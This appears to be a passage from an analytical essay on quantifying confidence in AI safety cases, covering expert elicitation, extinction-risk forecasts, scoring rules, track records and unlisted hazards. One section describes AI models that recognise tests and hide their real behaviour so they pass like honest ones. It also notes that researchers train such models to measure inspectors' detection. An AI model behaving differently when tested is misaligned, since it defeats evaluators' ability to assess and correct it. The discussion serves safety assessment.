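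Rae and Alexander consider why an expert might predict accidents better than anyone else. The expert might have private information, understand the causes, or be good at forecasting. Private information and forecasting skill help mainly when the past is a guide to the future. Understanding the causes can help even in a new situation, if the expert's model of those causes makes good predictions.

This is why they would give expert judgement extra weight only where people understand the local causes well. In their climate change example, scientists can calculate how a given rate of carbon dioxide emissions will affect global temperature, but predicting how governments will respond is a very different task. The claim about going offline within a day involves a similar pair of questions. An engineer who knows the company's servers can predict how long a shutdown takes once someone orders it,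 but cannot tell from that knowledge whether anyone will give the order.

For many critical systems, the required failure rate is so low that experts never find out whether they were right. Rae and Alexander argue that an expert who gives a probability for such a system is really endorsing its design and the care that went into it. They would rather have experts describe the risks and the strength of the evidence than measure the risk.

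But descriptions have the same weaknesses as the verbal grades in risk reports. Readers may interpret them differently, and they can't be used to check whether a system meets a numerical limit. Experts' judgements about rare accidents may also still have some value, despite the lack of evidence that they are accurate.

Rae and Alexander would reply that elicitation costs money and makes an analysis look more reliable, so the people who use it should show that the analysis really is more reliable. This is a strong objection to using an expert's figure as proof of safety, but a weaker one to using the figure to find out where experts disagree, because that does not require the figure to be accurate.

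### The case against extinction probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), raise similar doubts about estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, but argue that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a number nobody can justify.

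One way to justify a probability estimate for extinction from AI is to use a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Car insurers have a good one, but extinction from AI has no close precedent. Another way is to use a theory. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause extinction, but they can estimate how often one happens by extrapolating from thousands of smaller impacts. No comparable theory exists for the technology and politics that AI risk depends on.

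That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely between people. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

#### Could a track record show whom to trust?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's past scores would not help, because those scores barely reveal whether the forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. The events' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. By their calculation, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily,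 it would take about a hundred million.

These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck on ordinary events obscures the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 questions would be enough under either scoring rule. Nobody could collect 1,000 comparable cases of possible human extinction, so the argument still holds for extinction. It is less convincing for the smaller claims in a safety case, because some kinds of claim come up hundreds of times.

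#### Replies to the policy argument

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk from AI is negligible, and they oppose restricting AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One reader replied below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that policies should also work well if the risk is high. AI Futures' *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, a response to later work by Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly disputes that governments can separate out "speculative" risks and give them low priority.

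Another reader pointed out that the probability depends on what people do about the risk. One can estimate the chance of an asteroid disaster if nobody acts, but AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of building a useful product. A claim in a safety case avoids much of this difficulty if it specifies one system and its safeguards.

The burden of proof may also differ in a safety case. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss only reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk, because they think people who want restrictions have to justify them. But a developer who releases a dangerous system imposes a risk on other people, and may defend the release with a low estimate of that risk. By the same reasoning, the developer should have to justify the estimate.

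They do not object to companies using forecasts in their own decisions, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful. If someone has predicted several milestones well, we have some reason to trust their next prediction, although the milestone may be so narrow that it reveals little about real-world effects.

### What people gain from working out a figure

Working out a figure might improve a safety case even if the result is inaccurate. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to quantify confidence in the cyber argument but thought the process could improve it. They suggest that a realistic goal may be for developers and regulators to share a detailed understanding of the risks and of the work done to reduce them.

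Bloomfield and Rushby find separate figures useful because they show which subclaims assessors were less certain of. Jackson and colleagues add that an analyst can vary each input to a risk model and see how much the result changes. If it barely changes, an error in that input matters less.

These benefits are plausible, but neither Barrett and colleagues nor Bloomfield and Rushby tested whether reviewers who give numbers find more problems than reviewers who don't. In Barrett and colleagues' clearest example, outside reviewers of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch. They report that the reviewers succeeded partly because they were not strongly inclined to believe the system was safe, which is a good reason to use outside reviewers whether or not they give probabilities.

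Another risk is that an executive later reads a figure of 90% as a measurement when assessors chose it only to start a discussion. Rae and Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for activities that make a system seem safer but cannot show whether it is. Assessors could reduce this risk by keeping rough figures in their working papers and giving the executive the doubts that the discussion uncovered.

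### Ranges instead of single figures

An assessor who knows very little may prefer to give a range, such as 60% to 95%, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. In betting terms, the assessor might pay up to 60 cents for the ticket but refuse to sell it for less than 95 cents, because they lack the evidence to choose a single price.

A single figure can hide an expert's uncertainty about a probability. Suppose an expert thinks a disaster's true probability is equally likely to be one in a million, one in 1,000 or one in 10. The average is 3.4% and the median is 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that standard scoring rules reward people for reporting the average, although the median may be closer to what we mean by their true belief. The average is the right figure for calculating expected losses, but a reader who sees only 3.4% will not know that nearly all of it comes from the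 one-in-10 possibility.

Ranges become hard to use when combined. If each of the argument's seven parts has a range of 95% to 99.9%, and the parts are independent, the whole argument has a range of 70% to 99.3%, which is too wide to show whether it reaches 95%. A cautious decision-maker could use the lower end, but would then be relying on a single figure again.

Very wide probability ranges narrow slowly as evidence comes in. Suppose an assessor puts the probability of a claim between 0.1% and 99.9%, then sees a result that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule moves the range to about 1% to 99.99%. Even with this fairly strong evidence, the assessor still can't say whether the claim is probably true.

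Another way to produce a range is to build several risk models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement between such models justifies more confidence, while disagreement shows which assumptions matter most. This works only if the models differ enough that they do not all share the same mistake.

### Which claims people can check

The arguments so far apply more strongly to some parts of a safety case than to others. A confidence figure for a test result can be based on a long record, but there may be no record for whether a model hides its behaviour. The most useful questions about each claim are whether it has a reference class and whether assessors ever find out if they were right.

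| Claim | Reference class | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The test produced the reported result | Other results that someone has audited | Quick and clear, by checking the records or running the test again |
| The test represents real use | Earlier tests, compared with what users later achieved | Slow, and mostly when a test turns out to be unrepresentative |
| The organisation will act as promised | Drills, product recalls and past emergencies | Frequent from drills but rare from real emergencies |
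| The list of hazards is complete | Earlier lists, compared with what later went wrong | Only when a list turns out to be incomplete |
| The model behaves the same when tested as in use | Models that researchers trained to behave differently | Clear for those models, but perhaps never for a model that hides the difference well |

Assessors can learn to judge the first claim well, though they may hardly need to, because someone can check the result. It is harder to judge whether a test is representative, but people can learn from past tests. If users of earlier models regularly got better results than the developer's testers did, an assessor has reason to expect the same again.

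For the claim that a company would take an AI model offline within a day, the quality of the reference class depends on how closely its incentives resemble those in a real emergency. Recalls of profitable products are probably more relevant than drills because a recall, like a shutdown, costs the company money. But a carmaker's decision to recall a car may be weak evidence about whether an AI company would withdraw its most valuable model.

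Completeness is difficult even for experienced people. Strigini thinks experts are fairly reliable at spotting errors in a design or analysis because they recognise familiar warning signs, but an omission may leave no such sign.

A further problem with the last claim in the table is that the usual evidence may look the same whether or not the claim is true. If a model can recognise tests and hide what it would otherwise do, it will pass the same tests as an honest model. An assessor would then learn nothing about this claim from hundreds of passes. Researchers can train models to behave differently under testing and measure how often inspectors catch them, but this only measures how well inspectors detect the kinds of hiding that the researchers thought of.

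When a claim has no useful record, Strigini suggests checking whether experts can explain how they used the evidence, so that others can examine their reasoning. Reviewers can test that explanation, but it does not show that a figure such as 99% is right.

### How long a record would have to be

Each part of the seven-part argument needed about 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%. Suppose an assessor has rated similar claims at 99.3%, and every one of them turned out to be true. How many such claims would we need before we could be 95% confident that the assessor is right at least 99.3% of the time?

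If the assessor were right exactly 99.3% of the time, the chance that n independent claims would all be true is 0.993ⁿ. This has to fall to 5% or less, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.993) ≈ 426.5.

The record therefore needs 427 claims, all of them true. If one is false, it needs 676. The same calculation gives the number of claims for other levels of accuracy:

| Accuracy to support | Claims needed, all true |
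|---|---|
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.3% | 427 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Even good assessors would often fail this test. An assessor who is right exactly 99.3% of the time has only a 5% chance of getting through 427 claims without an error, and one who is right 99.9% of the time has a 65% chance. Failing therefore shows only that the record doesn't support the figure, not that the assessor is inaccurate.

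The claims also have to be independent and of the same kind. A company that runs hundreds of evaluations a year could collect 427 checked test results fairly quickly, but they would have to come from many models, because results from a single model can all share one mistake. Claims about whether a test is representative take longer to check. If one were resolved each week, collecting 427 would take more than eight years. AI systems and the methods for testing them would change so much in that time that the early claims might no longer be relevant.

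No company will face 427 real emergencies in which to show that it withdraws dangerous models. It could run that many drills, but the results would directly support only a claim about drills. Applying them to emergencies requires the further claim that drills and emergencies are alike, and there is no comparable record to support that.

Combining different kinds of evidence can reduce the number of test cases needed, but only if someone can show that the methods fail independently. If two methods are each right 92% of the time and fail independently, both are wrong only 0.64% of the time, which is good enough. A clean record of 36 claims would support the 92% figure for each method. Without a theory of why the methods should fail independently, the direct way to show that they fail together less than 0.7% of the time is to observe 427 cases with no joint failure.

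A mathematical proof or a well-tested physical law can justify 99.3% confidence without a track record of hundreds of similar claims, as long as its assumptions hold. For example, an engineer might show that a model has no physical connection to a control system. When a claim about a new hazard has neither a long record nor a well-understood mechanism behind it, 99.3% expresses the assessor's conviction, and nobody else has good reason to treat it as a measurement.

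### Hazards that nobody has listed

Experts can give a probability only for a hazard that someone has described. Their figures for the listed hazards can therefore be accurate and still understate the total risk, as the reactor estimates did. Jackson and colleagues note that traditional risk assessment assumes analysts can identify most kinds of failure in advance, which is a poor assumption for AI systems with many possible uses.

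Bloomfield and Rushby give the same answer they gave Graydon and Holloway, which is to multiply confidence that the developer has dealt with the listed hazards by confidence that the list is complete. If these are 90% and 85%, the result is 76.5%. Even if the developer dealt with every listed hazard perfectly, the result could not exceed 85%.

This is better than leaving completeness out, but the 85% does not measure how likely the missing hazards are or how much harm they would do. The feedback is also one-sided, because a new kind of accident shows that a list was incomplete, but a year without one does not show that it was complete.

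One partial check is to have two teams list hazards separately and estimate the total from the overlap, as ecologists do with animal populations. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists, which makes 23 different hazards. If the teams worked independently and every hazard was equally easy to find, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25, so about two are missing. In practice, both teams will tend to find the obvious hazards, which makes the estimate too low. A hazard that nobody yet has the knowledge to imagine won't appear on any list, however many teams take part.

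The cyber template relies on monitoring after release, but Barrett and colleagues point out that the monitoring may not detect an attack unlike any before it. Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to assess the risk from that doubt, which would require knowing how likely and how harmful the unknown attack is.

One proposal is to rely more on resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. A hospital with tested offline backups, for instance, may be able to restore its records after many kinds of attack, including some that nobody predicted. Experts can judge how well the backups work without listing every attack, although a new attack could still damage the backups.

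### What each use of a figure requires

A confidence figure may be reliable enough for one purpose but not for another, just as some risk models can rank countermeasures without estimating the total risk accurately.

Ranking doubts (defeaters) requires the figures to be in roughly the right order. An assessor who gives every defeater a probability 20 points too high still ranks them in the same order. But the gaps between the figures must be larger than the random variation. The GPT-4o-mini panel put the two most likely defeaters at 73% and 71%, with standard deviations of 4 and 6 points between runs. If the variation is normally distributed and independent, a single run would reverse their order about 39% of the time. It is reasonable to rank both above the defeater the panel put at 19%, if that figure is sound.

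Developers also need more than probabilities to decide which doubts to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues would prioritize doubts ("defeaters") that are likely to be true, easy to investigate, or likely to force large changes to the system. Large changes should come early because they can make finished safety work useless.

**Comparing two versions of a safety case** requires the assessors to judge both in the same way. Suppose better monitoring raises the figure for the detection claim from 0.6 to 0.8. Under the product rule, confidence in the seven-day claim rises by one third, from 0.22 to 0.29. The increase would still be one third even if all the other figures were wrong, as long as they were the same in both versions.

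The comparison fails if one version states more of its assumptions than the other. Multiplying the confidence in seven parts, each at 99%, gives 93.2%. If the developer writes down an eighth assumption that was there all along and gives it 99%, the result falls to 92.3%. The more careful argument then looks worse, so a developer comparing versions should first check that both state the same assumptions.

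Passing a threshold requires a figure that is accurate at the level of the threshold, a calculation that combines the claims correctly, and a result that allows for hazards not on the list. Jackson and colleagues think many current risk models produce something closer to a minimum estimate of risk, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur.

A minimum estimate can still show that a system is too dangerous. Suppose the limit is one disaster in 1,000 years, and reliable estimates for the listed hazards already add up to one in 200 years. The system fails, because unlisted hazards can only increase the total. If the listed hazards add up to one in 5,000 years, the system has not yet passed, because the unlisted hazards might push the total over the limit.
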